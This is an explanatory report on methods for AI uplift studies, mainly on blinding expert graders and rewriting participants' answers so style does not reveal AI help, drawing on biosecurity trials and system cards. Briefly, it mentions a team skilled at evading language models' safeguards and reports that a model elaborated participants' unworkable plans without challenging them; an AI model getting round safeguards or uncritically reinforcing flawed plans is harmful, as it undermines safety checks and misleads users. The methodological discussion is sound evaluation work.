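# Rewriting participants' answers before expert grading in AI uplift studies

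## Why experts should not know which answers had AI help

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. The task may be an everyday one, such as writing computer code, or one relevant to misuse, such as planning laboratory work that a malicious amateur might attempt. In many of these studies, experts score participants' written answers. Experts can often recognize prose written with a language model, and they may score it differently just because they recognize it. One remedy is to rewrite every answer into a common form before the experts see it, but a rewrite can change the substance of an answer along with its style.

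### How an uplift study works

Researchers randomly assign participants to an AI arm, which gets access to the AI system, or a control arm, which gets only other resources, such as the internet. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in skill and motivation, and a later difference in their scores can be attributed to the AI access.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run AI uplift studies or were running one. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomized trials with at least an AI arm and a control arm. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000. Biology was the most common subject, and seven studies looked in some way at worst-case misuse. Uplift is always relative to what the control arm had, and some researchers allowed only basic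 internet search while others gave participants human experts to consult.

Each participant writes an answer, for instance a procedure for a laboratory task. Experts grade it against a rubric, a list of points to check and score, each of which is a rubric item. The researchers then average the scores in each arm and compare them in one of two ways:

- uplift as a difference = mean score of the AI arm − mean score of the control arm
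- uplift as a ratio = mean score of the AI arm ÷ mean score of the control arm

Reporting a result in percentage points or as a ratio changes how large it sounds. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), control students answered 56.3 percent of test questions correctly after a study session, and AI access added 7.2 percentage points. As a ratio, that is about 1.13, or a 13 percent improvement.

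### Why removing the label is not enough

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so researchers can rarely blind them. But researchers can blind the graders by not telling them which arm an answer comes from. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed regard this as a partial fix, because it does not remove participants' own expectations of the AI.

In its guideline on blinding, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the usual steps. Researchers should remove metadata from the answers, shuffle their order, and use graders who have no other part in the study. They should also measure how far graders agree with one another. These steps are sensible, but they leave the wording of the answers unchanged.

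The prose contains many cues, or features that let a grader infer the arm. AI-assisted answers tend to be longer. They often have headings and bulleted lists where a person writing under time pressure would write one paragraph, and their grammar and tone stay consistent throughout. Stock phrases are another cue. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers how they spotted AI-written articles. Readers most often cited vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "vibrant". Formulaic structure, including vaguely optimistic conclusions, was nearly as common.

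Even typography can differ between AI and human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a script that converted special characters and markup to plain forms. The script changed 46.2 percent of the AI rewrites of scientific abstracts and 17.1 percent of the human-written abstracts.

How well people read these cues depends heavily on how often they use language models for writing. Russell and colleagues found that people who seldom did so flagged 56.7 percent of AI-written articles as AI, but also about 52 percent of human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often did so flagged 92.7 percent of the AI articles and only 3 or 4 percent of the human ones, and their majority vote was wrong on just one of 300 articles. The articles were general nonfiction and the models all dated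 from 2024, so the figures may not apply to technical procedures or newer models. Still, a scientist who drafts papers with a chatbot every week probably resembles the second group more than the first.

A grader who recognizes AI prose can better guess which arm an answer came from, but the guess will sometimes be wrong. Some participants in the AI arm will take the model's advice and write in their own words, and some in the control arm will cheat by using AI.

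### How recognition changes a score

Recognition would be harmless if graders did nothing with it. Suppose instead that they take *d* points off any answer they believe had AI help. They hold that belief about a share *t* of the AI arm's answers and a share *f* of the control arm's. Then:

measured uplift = true uplift − *d* × (*t* − *f*)

When graders cannot tell the arms apart, *t* and *f* are nearly equal, so a penalty for suspected AI text lowers both means by about the same amount and barely changes the difference between them. With a penalty of half a point, the error is about 0.02 points at the inexperienced readers' detection rates above and about 0.45 points at the experienced readers' rates. The bias therefore grows as graders get better at recognizing AI prose. If graders give suspected AI text a bonus instead, *d* is negative and, by the same formula, the study overstates the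 uplift.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found evidence for the penalty in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. Five admissions officers at an American master's program each rated up to 100 essays for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, the officers would rank the AI-written one as more suspect about 70 percent of the time. Quality ratings fell as suspicion rose, even after the researchers adjusted for an automated measure of quality and for whether detection software classified the essay as AI-written. After adjusting for suspicion, the software's result made no detectable difference to the rating. This is a correlation, and an officer who finds an essay hollow may both rate it lower and suspect AI use. The program also forbade AI use, so the officers had a reason to disapprove of it that graders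 in an uplift study would not have.

A teacher-recruitment experiment in Ghana comes closer to rubric grading. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025, *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*) worked with a nonprofit that places recent graduates in rural schools. Applicants each wrote six short essays. Screeners, who were staff or alumni of the program, graded each essay from 1 to 5 against written criteria, which did not include whether the applicant had used a language model. The language model GPT-4 graded the same essays against the same criteria. The researchers randomized whether the grade that counted toward an interview was the human's, GPT-4's, or that of a human who had seen GPT-4's recommendation. The comparison here uses the grades that screeners entered before seeing any recommendation, which gives a human grade and a GPT-4 grade for all 4,182 answers in 697 applications.

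Detection software classified about 45 percent of the answers as written by a language model. At the same threshold, it flagged none of the answers from the previous year's applicants, who wrote before ChatGPT came out. The flagged answers were about 11 percent longer than the others and much less likely to contain specific personal information.

Human screeners graded the flagged answers about 10 percent higher than the rest, while GPT-4 graded them 13 percent higher. Screeners graded unflagged answers 0.67 of a point lower than GPT-4 did, and with controls for length and applicant background, the gap was a further 0.17 of a point wider on flagged answers. Early on, screeners favored flagged answers about as much as GPT-4 did, but as they read more applications, the extra credit they gave those answers halved.

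This evidence has two limitations. Applicants chose whether to use a language model, so those who did may have differed in other ways. GPT-4 may also favor text like its own, in which case part of the apparent human discount comes from GPT-4 grading that text too highly. But the gap widened as screeners gained experience, as one would expect if they were learning the cues, and a constant bias in GPT-4's grades would not explain that.

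A discount of 0.17 is about a sixth of a standard deviation of the human grades. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, AI access changed test scores by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. The settings are too different for a proper comparison, but a grading bias of this size could hide a good part of a real effect, which in a study of misuse would make a model look safer than it is.

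Graders can also err the other way and trust fluent text too readily. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers prompted language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers found with their own findings. Crowdworkers caught fewer of the factual errors when the text was more assertive. In the most assertive text, they reported two types of error at rates of 2.6 and 2.2 percent, while the researchers reported them at 19.3 and 24.6 percent. Specialists with a rubric should do better than crowdworkers, but they are unlikely to be immune.

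AI help can make an answer sound more expert without making it correspondingly better. *Diptych* (2026) describes a tool that helps music producers compare recordings. After using it, people wrote longer judgments with more technical vocabulary, citing stereo width and compression where they had previously given a plain impression. Expert support for their judgments did not increase to match. A hurried grader could easily mistake the technical vocabulary in such answers for knowledge.

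The Ghanaian screeners may well have both rewarded polish and distrusted its source. When these two tendencies offset each other, neither is visible in an average.

Blinding will not help when the rubric itself awards points for polish. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, broke down the scores that three readers gave to 30 Korean essays on a 100-point rubric. Essays by language models averaged 18.35 points more than students' essays, and spelling and suitable register accounted for 44.7 percent of that gap. The sample included only six student essays, but researchers who want to measure technical knowledge should still leave such items out of the rubric.

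This invented example shows how an expert could recognize AI help in an answer even when the rubric scores only content. Participants must explain how to prepare 250 mL of a 0.5 molar solution of table salt. The rubric has five items worth two points each: using the right mass of salt (7.3 g), dissolving it in less than the final volume of water, topping up to 250 mL, mixing, and labeling the bottle. A control participant covers the first four items in one untidy paragraph but forgets the label. An AI-arm participant covers the same four under neat headings, also forgets the label, and ends with a line about the importance of good documentation. Both answers deserve 8 out of 10.

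A suspicious grader gives the control answer 8 and the AI-arm answer 7, withholding a point for mixing because the step "reads as pasted in". A trusting grader gives the same answers 8 and 9, counting the line about documentation as half a label. If they scored every pair of answers in the study this way, the first grader would report an uplift of −1 and the second an uplift of +1, when the true uplift is zero. Checking agreement between graders would not reliably catch this, because two suspicious graders would agree closely with each other.

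### Style normalization and its two requirements

Style normalization means putting all answers into a common form before grading so that style no longer reveals which participants had AI help. A language model or a human editor rewrites each answer, and the graders see only the rewritten version.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used the method in a related study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which experts reviewed research proposals by human scientists and by an AI system. The scientists and the AI system filled in the same template. A language model then converted every proposal into one writing and formatting style "without changing the original content". The researchers tested on a small scale whether experts could still tell the human and AI proposals apart, and the first author read each human proposal to check that the conversion had preserved its content.

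Those two checks correspond to the two requirements of normalization. The rewritten versions must hide the participant's study arm, so that graders cannot infer it from style, and they must leave the scored content unchanged. The second requirement is called fidelity, the degree to which a rewritten version keeps every scored claim, error and omission of the original. Errors and omissions are included because they are part of what the study measures. For example, a rewriter who adds the missing label to the salt solution gives the participant two unearned points.

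Each edit to an answer may remove a sign of AI help, but it may also change a claim. Even the plain-character script described earlier, which is about the lightest rewrite possible, would be risky on a laboratory procedure. It turns superscript digits into ordinary ones, so 10⁵ cells becomes 105 cells. Heavier rewriting requires the editor to decide what the participant meant. If a participant writes "add the salt and water up to 250", an editor who turns this into a smooth sentence has to decide whether the salt dissolves first, which is a rubric item.

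Some evidence suggests that style and substance can be separated. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) reports that after AI assistants rewrote people's messages, software was less able to identify the authors by style but could still largely identify them by topic. However, human graders may notice things that software does not, and keeping the topic is much easier than keeping the claims, since a rewrite could get the mass of salt in a procedure wrong and still be about salt.

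Some cues that an answer had AI help are part of its content. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) lists concrete detail and factual errors as cues, alongside formatting and fluency. If AI access leads people to write more complete procedures, completeness will hint at which answers had AI help, but it is also the effect the researchers want to measure. A rewriter could hide that cue only by removing the effect. Rewriting should remove only what the rubric does not score, so researchers have to settle the rubric before they can decide what counts as style.

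## What published uplift studies say about blinding their graders

Published uplift studies on biological misuse rarely include more than a sentence on whether graders were blinded, and often omit it. When a study omits it, the researchers may have let graders see who had AI help, or they may have blinded the graders and left this out of a public document they had already cut for security reasons.

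### Graders who could not see the arm

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) contains the clearest statement about blinding. The study tested GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have kept much of its design. Half of its 100 participants were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students. OpenAI gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Every participant wrote answers to five research tasks about creating a biological threat, most of which took 20 to 30 minutes.

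Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a detailed rubric for each task, with 10-point scales for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A virologist from the firm scored the answers, a second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an automated grader. The human graders did not see whether a participant had used the model or only a search engine.

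OpenAI describes its scoring without mentioning a template, rewriting, or asking graders to guess who had used GPT-4. It noticed that answers from the AI arm tended to be longer, so graders had at least one cue to which arm an answer came from.

GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both effects were small enough that even a modest bias from graders recognizing AI text could have changed them substantially. With the error of about 0.45 points calculated earlier for experienced readers, the students' true uplift would be 0.70 if graders penalized suspected AI text and −0.20 if they rewarded it. That calculation uses an invented half-point penalty or bonus, and these graders probably recognized less AI text than experienced readers would, because they had had only about a year to get used to ChatGPT's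 prose.

Two features of the scoring could have made a bias worse. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps in the same category, so a grader who leniently credited a vague first step could make a participant eligible for several later points. And if the second expert saw the first one's scores, as the word "confirmed" suggests, the check was not independent.

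### Studies that do not report blinding

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) does not mention blinding. In this study for the research organization RAND, 15 teams of three people each had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eleven also had one of two language models. The main comparison left out three of those eleven, which the researchers had added to study teams with unusual backgrounds.

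Eight experts scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, four judging the biology and four the operation. They submitted first scores on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score explained it first, then the expert with the highest, and then the others commented. Everyone then submitted a final score. On a combined measure of viability, the teams with a language model scored an average of 0.22 points lower than the teams without one, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64).

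A discussion like this can easily catch a technical point that one expert has missed, but it can just as easily spread a suspicion. If one expert remarks that a plan reads like a chatbot's work, the others hear it before they finalize their scores, so their agreement afterwards is no longer evidence that they judged the plan independently.

The experts may also have had other ways to recognize a plan. All 45 participants worked at RAND or Gryphon Scientific, as did four of the eight experts, two at each. An expert could have recognized a colleague's writing or heard at work which team had which tools. Mouton and colleagues do not report any steps to prevent this, though they may have taken some.

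One plan could be distinguished by its timing alone. It came from a team skilled at getting around language models' safeguards, which started and finished later than the rest. Only four experts scored the plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. It got the highest score of all 15. The researchers note the difference in procedure and left this team out of the main comparison, but the case illustrates that graders can learn about an answer from when and how it reaches them.

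Mouton and colleagues suggest making future plans easier to compare by giving every team the same background information and more specific planning guidance, to remove what they call "unhelpful variations". This would standardize what the teams start from without editing their prose. Some of the variation would be hard to classify as style or substance. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. An editor who cut that page as a quirk of style might also cut the team's reason for planning as it did.

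The AI company Anthropic describes several of its trials of Claude models in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safeguards it publishes with new models. Paskov and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as an example of published results that omit key details of method because of safety concerns. In the trial section of the later card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says the consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, but does not describe any masking of the answers.

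In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial that gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six participants had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not say who graded the protocols, whether the graders knew which arm each protocol came from, or whether the participants wrote to a common format.

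Listing critical failures leaves less to a grader's judgment than rating feasibility on a nine-point scale. But the grader still has to decide whether a vaguely worded step is a failure or just badly written, and with arms this small, a few such decisions can noticeably change an arm's average. If a grader wrongly found three extra failures in one of the six internet-only protocols, that arm's average would rise by half a failure.

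The same rubric was also used to score five protocols that the model wrote as an agent, with no human participant. If the graders read these alongside the others, they could compare the others with text written entirely by AI.

### Graders who judge the uplift itself

Blinding was hardly possible in a second trial reported in the same card. Ten biologists, all with access to Mythos Preview, wrote detailed plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and several outside experts graded each plan independently. Anthropic had decided in advance that a plan would count as a notable result if the graders judged it both credible and "substantially uplifted by the model". The graders couldn't judge how much the model had helped without knowing that the biologists had used one. They also noted cases where the model had elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it, so they had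 presumably seen the conversations or some account of them.

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but reports no control arm. The graders instead compare participants with their own estimate of how people without the model would do.

Anthropic seems to have asked for a similar judgment in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to the system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so.

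The cues that blinding is meant to remove could bias these estimates of time saved, though the estimates may well be right, and experts are better placed than most people to make them. A long, orderly report looks like weeks of work, and a grader who knows that a model produced much of it has to guess how long a person would have needed for the substance alone. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a grader can estimate that the model saved a lot of time on a plan that would not work.

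An exercise described in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes closer to testing what graders can infer. Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The same independent experts rated all five plans and could not reliably distinguish the specialists' work from the generalists'.

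This result is weak evidence about whether graders can recognize AI help, because all five teams had it. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether the graders made explicit guesses or simply gave overlapping scores. Guesses would prove little with only five plans, since a grader picking two at random would name both specialist teams correctly one time in ten. The shared model may also have contributed to the result by giving all five plans similar vocabulary and structure, which would have hidden differences that graders would otherwise have noticed.

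### Outcomes that depend less on prose

Two studies from 2026 rely much less on how participants write. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices carry out laboratory tasks with or without language models, and blinded assessors judged the physical results. Assessors can check whether cells grew in a dish without seeing any sign that a chatbot wrote the instructions. Novices with language models did about 1.4 times as well across the tasks, but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with no benefit or even some harm.

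Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided the problem in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by testing novices on eight sets of biology questions, largely with fixed answers. Formatting, such as bullet points, doesn't affect whether an answer matches the key. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them.

Answering questions and handling cells are different skills, so it would be a mistake to attribute the gap between these two results to grading. Both designs also have drawbacks. A fixed-answer question gives participants the problem to think about, whereas someone planning real work has to notice it first. A laboratory trial needs benches, supplies and weeks of supervision, and running one for the most dangerous procedures would be irresponsible. Researchers who want to know whether AI helps people plan such work will probably keep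 collecting written plans that need grading.

| Study | What the graders scored | Blinding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Short written answers | Human graders did not see the arm |
| Mouton and colleagues | Long written plans | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Written protocols | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, protocol trial | Written protocols | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, scenario trial | Long written plans | Graders apparently knew that all participants had AI |
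| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, crop disease exercise | Written research plans | Not reported; all teams had AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Physical laboratory results | Blinded assessment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly fixed answers | Matters little with an answer key |

### What practitioners say about blinding and missing details

People who run uplift studies seem to worry more about blinding participants than about blinding graders. Paskov and colleagues identified nine methodological challenges from their 16 interviews, from the choice of control arm to models that change mid-study. The list does not include graders recognizing AI prose. They mention blinded grading only as the partial fix already described, when discussing participants' expectations of the AI.

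Paskov and colleagues let researchers treat participants' expectations either as a distortion to remove or as part of how people really use AI. A participant who works harder because the chatbot inspires confidence would presumably do the same outside the study. Graders' expectations can only be a distortion. A bad protocol will fail in a real laboratory however well it is written, so any point a grader gives or withholds because of style is an error.

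The interviews also help explain why so little information is public. One interviewee said of the model cards in which companies report their tests that "it's often very difficult to know what was actually done". The interviewee's examples were whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked on an intensive planning exercise, which are more basic details than blinding. When companies omit even these, their silence about graders is weak evidence of how they graded. Three of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews were unlikely ever to be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

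Interviewees proposed some remedies. One said researchers can negotiate publication rights in their contracts with AI companies, though Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on who has more bargaining power. Another wanted advisory boards of scientists and security experts to help decide what is safe to release. Paskov and colleagues also describe tiered reporting, in which vetted readers see more than the public does.

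Keeping tasks and rubrics confidential makes sense because they could help an attacker. Publishing whether graders knew which study arm an answer came from, however, would not help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI withheld its full task list and rubrics as too hazardous to share, but still reported that its human graders could not see who had used GPT-4.

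## Deciding what to standardize and collecting answers in a fixed form

Researchers need to decide what the score is meant to measure before they standardize answers. If it is meant to measure technical knowledge, a correct procedure deserves full marks even if it is written as one untidy paragraph. If it is meant to measure whether someone else could follow the document, clear organization should count, because a person at the bench can easily miss a step in the middle of a long paragraph. In that case, an AI system that helps people write clearer instructions has given them real help, and tidying every answer before grading would hide that help.

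A study could reasonably measure either content or clarity. But if the researchers don't choose which to measure, each grader will decide alone, and some will take points off for disorganized answers while others won't. Researchers who want both can have graders score content on a standardized version and clarity on the original. Graders may recognize AI prose in the original, which could bias the clarity score, so it should stay separate from the content score.

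### Cues, content and features that are both

Once the researchers have settled the purpose, they can sort the features of an answer into three groups:

- Pure cues hint at who wrote the answer but earn no points. Examples are curly quotation marks, greetings, stock phrases and a closing offer of further help. A rewriter can remove them.
- Scored content includes quantities, steps, conditions such as temperature, and omissions. It has to stay as the participant left it, right or wrong.
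- Mixed features are cues that can also affect the score. Length, order, hedging, citations and level of detail all belong here, and each needs its own decision.

Hedging shows why the mixed features are difficult. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two prompts for rewriting sentences from peer reviews so that their style no longer reveals whether a person or an AI wrote them. The first tells the model to preserve the critique fully but remove hedges and abbreviations, and to aim for 12 to 25 words. The second tightens the limit to 12 to 18 words and allows only statements of fact, so a suggestion to add an experiment becomes a statement that the experiment is absent.

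That may suit peer reviews, where the aim was to isolate the idea behind each sentence, but the same rules would remove information that graders need from a laboratory procedure. Suppose a participant writes "keep it at 37 °C, I think, or maybe room temperature". If the rewrite drops the hedge, the answer becomes "keep it at 37 °C", and a grader who would have given half credit gives full credit. A tight word limit would also remove conditions such as "only if the solution is still cloudy".

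Admissions of doubt raise a similar problem. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) uses AI judges to rank research ideas from four AI sources. Only one source attached notes flagging design choices it had left open, so the researchers removed the notes before judging. In a pilot with five problems, leaving them in had lowered that source's rank by about one place. This is weak evidence because the pilot was small and had no human judges, but human graders might well penalize candor in the same way.

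In an uplift study, though, "I don't know whether to dissolve the salt first" is evidence of what the participant knows. Whether the rewriter can delete it depends on the rubric. If a gap scores zero whether or not the participant admits it, the rewriter can delete the admission but must not fill the gap. If graders may give partial credit for spotting a problem, the admission can affect the score, so the rewriter should keep it.

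The other mixed features need the same treatment. The order of steps matters when a participant has to dissolve salt before topping up the water, but it rarely matters whether the list of materials comes first or last. A rewriter can replace every citation with the same neutral marker unless the rubric scores sources, in which case a made-up reference is an error and has to be kept. Detail should stay wherever a rubric item might depend on it, though rewriting tends to lose it. Equalizing length would require adding or cutting content, so answers will usually still differ somewhat in length.

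### Deriving a "must not change" list from the rubric

Besides an instruction to preserve the content, a rewriter needs a list of what must not change. Researchers can write this list by going through the rubric and noting, for each item, any wording that could make the difference between full and half credit, or between half credit and none.

In this invented example, participants design an experiment to test whether warmer water makes baker's yeast produce more gas.

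| Rubric item | Must not change | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Compares at least two water temperatures | Every temperature and unit, including a missing unit | Whether the temperatures appear in a sentence or a list |
| Uses equal amounts of yeast and sugar | The amounts, and any statement that they are equal | Synonyms such as "the same" and "identical" |
| Includes a tube without yeast | Whether the tube exists and what it contains | Where the answer mentions it, if order doesn't matter |
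| Measures gas after a stated time | The method, the time and the order of steps | Headings and numbering style |
| Repeats the experiment | The number of repeats, including vague ones | Sentence structure |

The list of things to leave unchanged should include vague wording, because a rewriter will be tempted to make it specific. "Repeat a few times" must not become "repeat three times". If a participant gives two different temperatures for the same tube, the rewriter must keep both, since a grader may deduct a point for the contradiction.

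Negations, units and limits such as "at least" or "below" belong on every list, whatever the rubric, because they can reverse or alter an instruction while taking up almost no space. Critical failures also need their own entries, especially if they appear in the rubric only in general terms.

Omissions are hard to list because the text contains nothing to point to, so a general rule covers them better. The rewritten answer must not satisfy any rubric item that the original did not. The rubric may still miss a valid approach, so a specialist should read some pilot answers and add to the list whatever a knowledgeable grader would care about. The researchers should then finalize the list before anyone sees the real answers, so that no one can adjust it to favor one arm of the study.

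### Templates that participants fill in

The simplest way to get answers in a common form is to have participants write them that way. A template can specify fields, require numbered steps and plain text, and limit the length. This has a great advantage over later rewriting because the participants, who know what they meant to say, do the formatting themselves.

The shared template in the study by Si and colleagues had fields for a title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. The human and AI writers also received the same worked example. The template gave the proposals the same structure, but the AI ones were still nearly a third longer on average (1,186 words versus 902). A grader who associates long answers with AI could have used length to guess who wrote a proposal.

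A plain-text box likewise removes only some formatting. It strips bold type and headings, but text pasted from a chatbot may still contain the asterisks and number signs that produced them. These symbols are more conspicuous than the formatting itself, so the answers usually need to be cleaned afterwards.

Length limits make answers more similar in length, but they can distort the measurement. *ResearchStudio-Idea* limited the motivation section of each idea to 259–330 words and the method section to 449–866, ranges based on published papers. A minimum encourages padding, and a maximum makes participants choose what to leave out. Participants with a chatbot can ask it to shorten their text, while those without one have to spend time doing it themselves. A maximum that is too low for a complete answer also limits the highest scores, which would hide uplift if those scores are mostly in the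 AI arm. One option is to have a specialist write a complete answer, set the maximum well above its length, and have no minimum.

The same paper also required every method to include equations with explanations, so that the judges would not reward technical appearance. But equations are part of an answer's content. In the yeast example, this would be like requiring every participant to calculate a rate of gas production, which some would never have thought of doing.

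Field names can have the same effect. A field called "controls" reminds participants to include them. *Using the Experimental Design Ability Test (EDAT)* (Sirum, 2011) describes a test in which students respond in their own words to an everyday life-science problem. The test measures how well they understand the criteria for good experimental design, so a form that listed those criteria as fields would give away much of what the test measures.

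Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, measured how much reminders of what to report can improve the completeness of written answers. They gave 41 master's and doctoral students four hours to write the methods section of a report on a medical trial, working from the trial's real protocol. For three of the section's six parts, chosen at random, the students saw bullet points above the answer boxes listing what to report, along with examples of good reporting. For the other three, they had only a blank box. Assessors who did not know which parts had come with reminders scored completeness from 0 to 10, and the average was 7.1 with reminders and 5.0 without.

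These students had the information in front of them and still left much of it out when nothing reminded them. Answers written without reminders may therefore understate what participants know, but adding reminders may make the answers overstate what participants would have done unaided. A template with only field names should have a smaller effect, since the reminders in this trial were much more detailed.

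Another trial, *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT)*, tested a lighter prompt, a customized checklist for authors revising papers for more than 40 medical journals. It made no overall difference to the completeness of their reports. The checklist came late and didn't explain how to apply each item, and the journals already endorsed the guidelines behind it. Participants see a template's field names while they are still planning their answers, so the effect of those names could fall anywhere between these two results.

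Even if both arms get the same template, the comparison may be unfair because the template may help one arm more. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a template 80 percent of the AI arm and 50 percent of the control arm include a tube without yeast as a control, an uplift of 30 percentage points. Adding a "controls" field might raise the shares to 90 and 85 percent, reducing the uplift to 5 points, because the chatbot had already been reminding the AI arm to include one. But control-arm participants who don't know what a control is may leave the field blank, while those in the AI arm paste the field's name into the chatbot. The shares might then be 95 and 55 percent, increasing the uplift to 40 points.

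Researchers can measure this effect by randomizing the template as well as the AI access:

effect of template on uplift = (AI arm − control arm, with template) − (AI arm − control arm, without template)

In the invented cases, this gives −25 and +10 points. The drawback is that it needs a large sample, because with four equal groups the standard error of this effect is twice that of the uplift itself. With 110 participants, the median in the studies that Paskov and colleagues collected, the standard error would be about 0.38 standard deviations, so only a very large effect would show up clearly.

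Most studies will therefore have to use field names that reveal little about the rubric, such as "materials", "steps" and "anything else", which suit almost any procedure. Names like "controls", "safety checks" and "troubleshooting" reveal much more. Researchers can test a template by showing someone a blank copy without the task and asking them to guess what the graders will look for.

### Cleaning answers by fixed rules

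A script can remove any remaining differences in typography by applying the same rules to every answer. A rule that turns curly quotation marks into straight ones can't change what a participant claimed. Anyone can rerun the script and see exactly what it did, which isn't possible with a language model or a human editor.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026) lists all the rules its script applied. The script removed web markup and the asterisks around emphasized words, converted quotation marks, dashes, superscripts and subscripts to plain characters, and replaced line breaks with single spaces. It changed 46.2 percent of AI rewrites and 17.1 percent of human abstracts.

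The two percentages probably overstate the difference to expect in an uplift study, because the human abstracts had already passed through publishing and indexing systems that converted most special characters to plain ones. If participants use a word processor that curls quotation marks automatically, the script could have plenty to change in either arm. But if it does change more answers in the AI arm, any faulty rule will also damage more answers there, and the damage won't cancel out when the arms are compared.

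Rules that were harmless for training detection software on abstracts could do real damage to a procedure:

- The script flattens superscripts, as in the earlier example of 10⁵ cells. Writing the number as 10^5 would preserve the value.
- It turns minus signs and the dashes used in ranges into the same hyphen. A range from −80 to −20 °C, written with a dash, becomes "-80--20 °C".
- It replaces special characters with standard equivalents, which turns 2½ hours into 21⁄2 hours.
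- It removes line breaks, so "add to tube 2" followed by step 3 becomes "add to tube 2 3.", and the reader has to work out where one step ends.

A separate set of rules in the study removed chatbot openings such as "Here is a rewritten version:". These rules matched only 0.4 percent of the rewrites and worked well there. But one trigger phrase was "Below is", so a participant's answer that began "Below is the procedure for 250 mL at room temperature:", followed by a line break, would lose the volume and temperature.

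These failures are predictable, so they are easy to prevent. Researchers can test the script on pilot answers with awkward numbers and units, and have it list every quantity before and after cleaning and flag any difference.

However, cleaning has little effect on wording. In the same study, detection software trained on one model version's cleaned text still caught a median of 99.9 percent of that version's rewrites and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human abstracts. Human graders haven't had that training, but they can see the same vocabulary.

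Some researchers standardize only the formatting. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-written papers and 15 human-written ones. The researchers removed the conference templates, fonts and layouts from the human papers so that formatting would not reveal their source. This removes a strong cue with little effort, but any cues in the prose would have remained.

### What handwritten and typed essays show about presentation

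Presentation can change a score even when every word stays the same. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, found this when prospective teachers began taking a writing test on computers. In *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay*, Powers, Fowles and colleagues (1994) had expected handwritten essays to score lower than typed ones.

According to Education Week (1994), researchers asked 32 students to write one essay by hand and one on a computer. They then told typists to copy the handwritten essays without correcting spelling or grammar. The typed essays were also converted to handwriting, according to Farnum, Fowles and colleagues' 1992 research report on the study. Graders gave higher average scores to the handwritten versions, regardless of how the student had originally written the essay.

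Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, found the same pattern in essays from grades 4, 8 and 10. Typed copies scored between 1.4 and 2.3 points lower than handwritten ones on a scale from 4 to 20, depending on the grade and the line spacing. Mistakes were easier to see in print, and readers marked an average of 8.2 spelling errors in the typed essays but 4.7 when the same essays were handwritten. Some readers also felt closer to a writer whose handwriting they could see.

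In a second study, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (Russell and Tao, 2004), eight graders scored another 60 essays in four forms, again on a scale from 4 to 20. No grader saw the same essay twice.

| Form of the same essays | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original handwriting | 15.30 |
| Typed, with errors kept | 14.02 |
| Typed, with spelling corrected | 14.83 |
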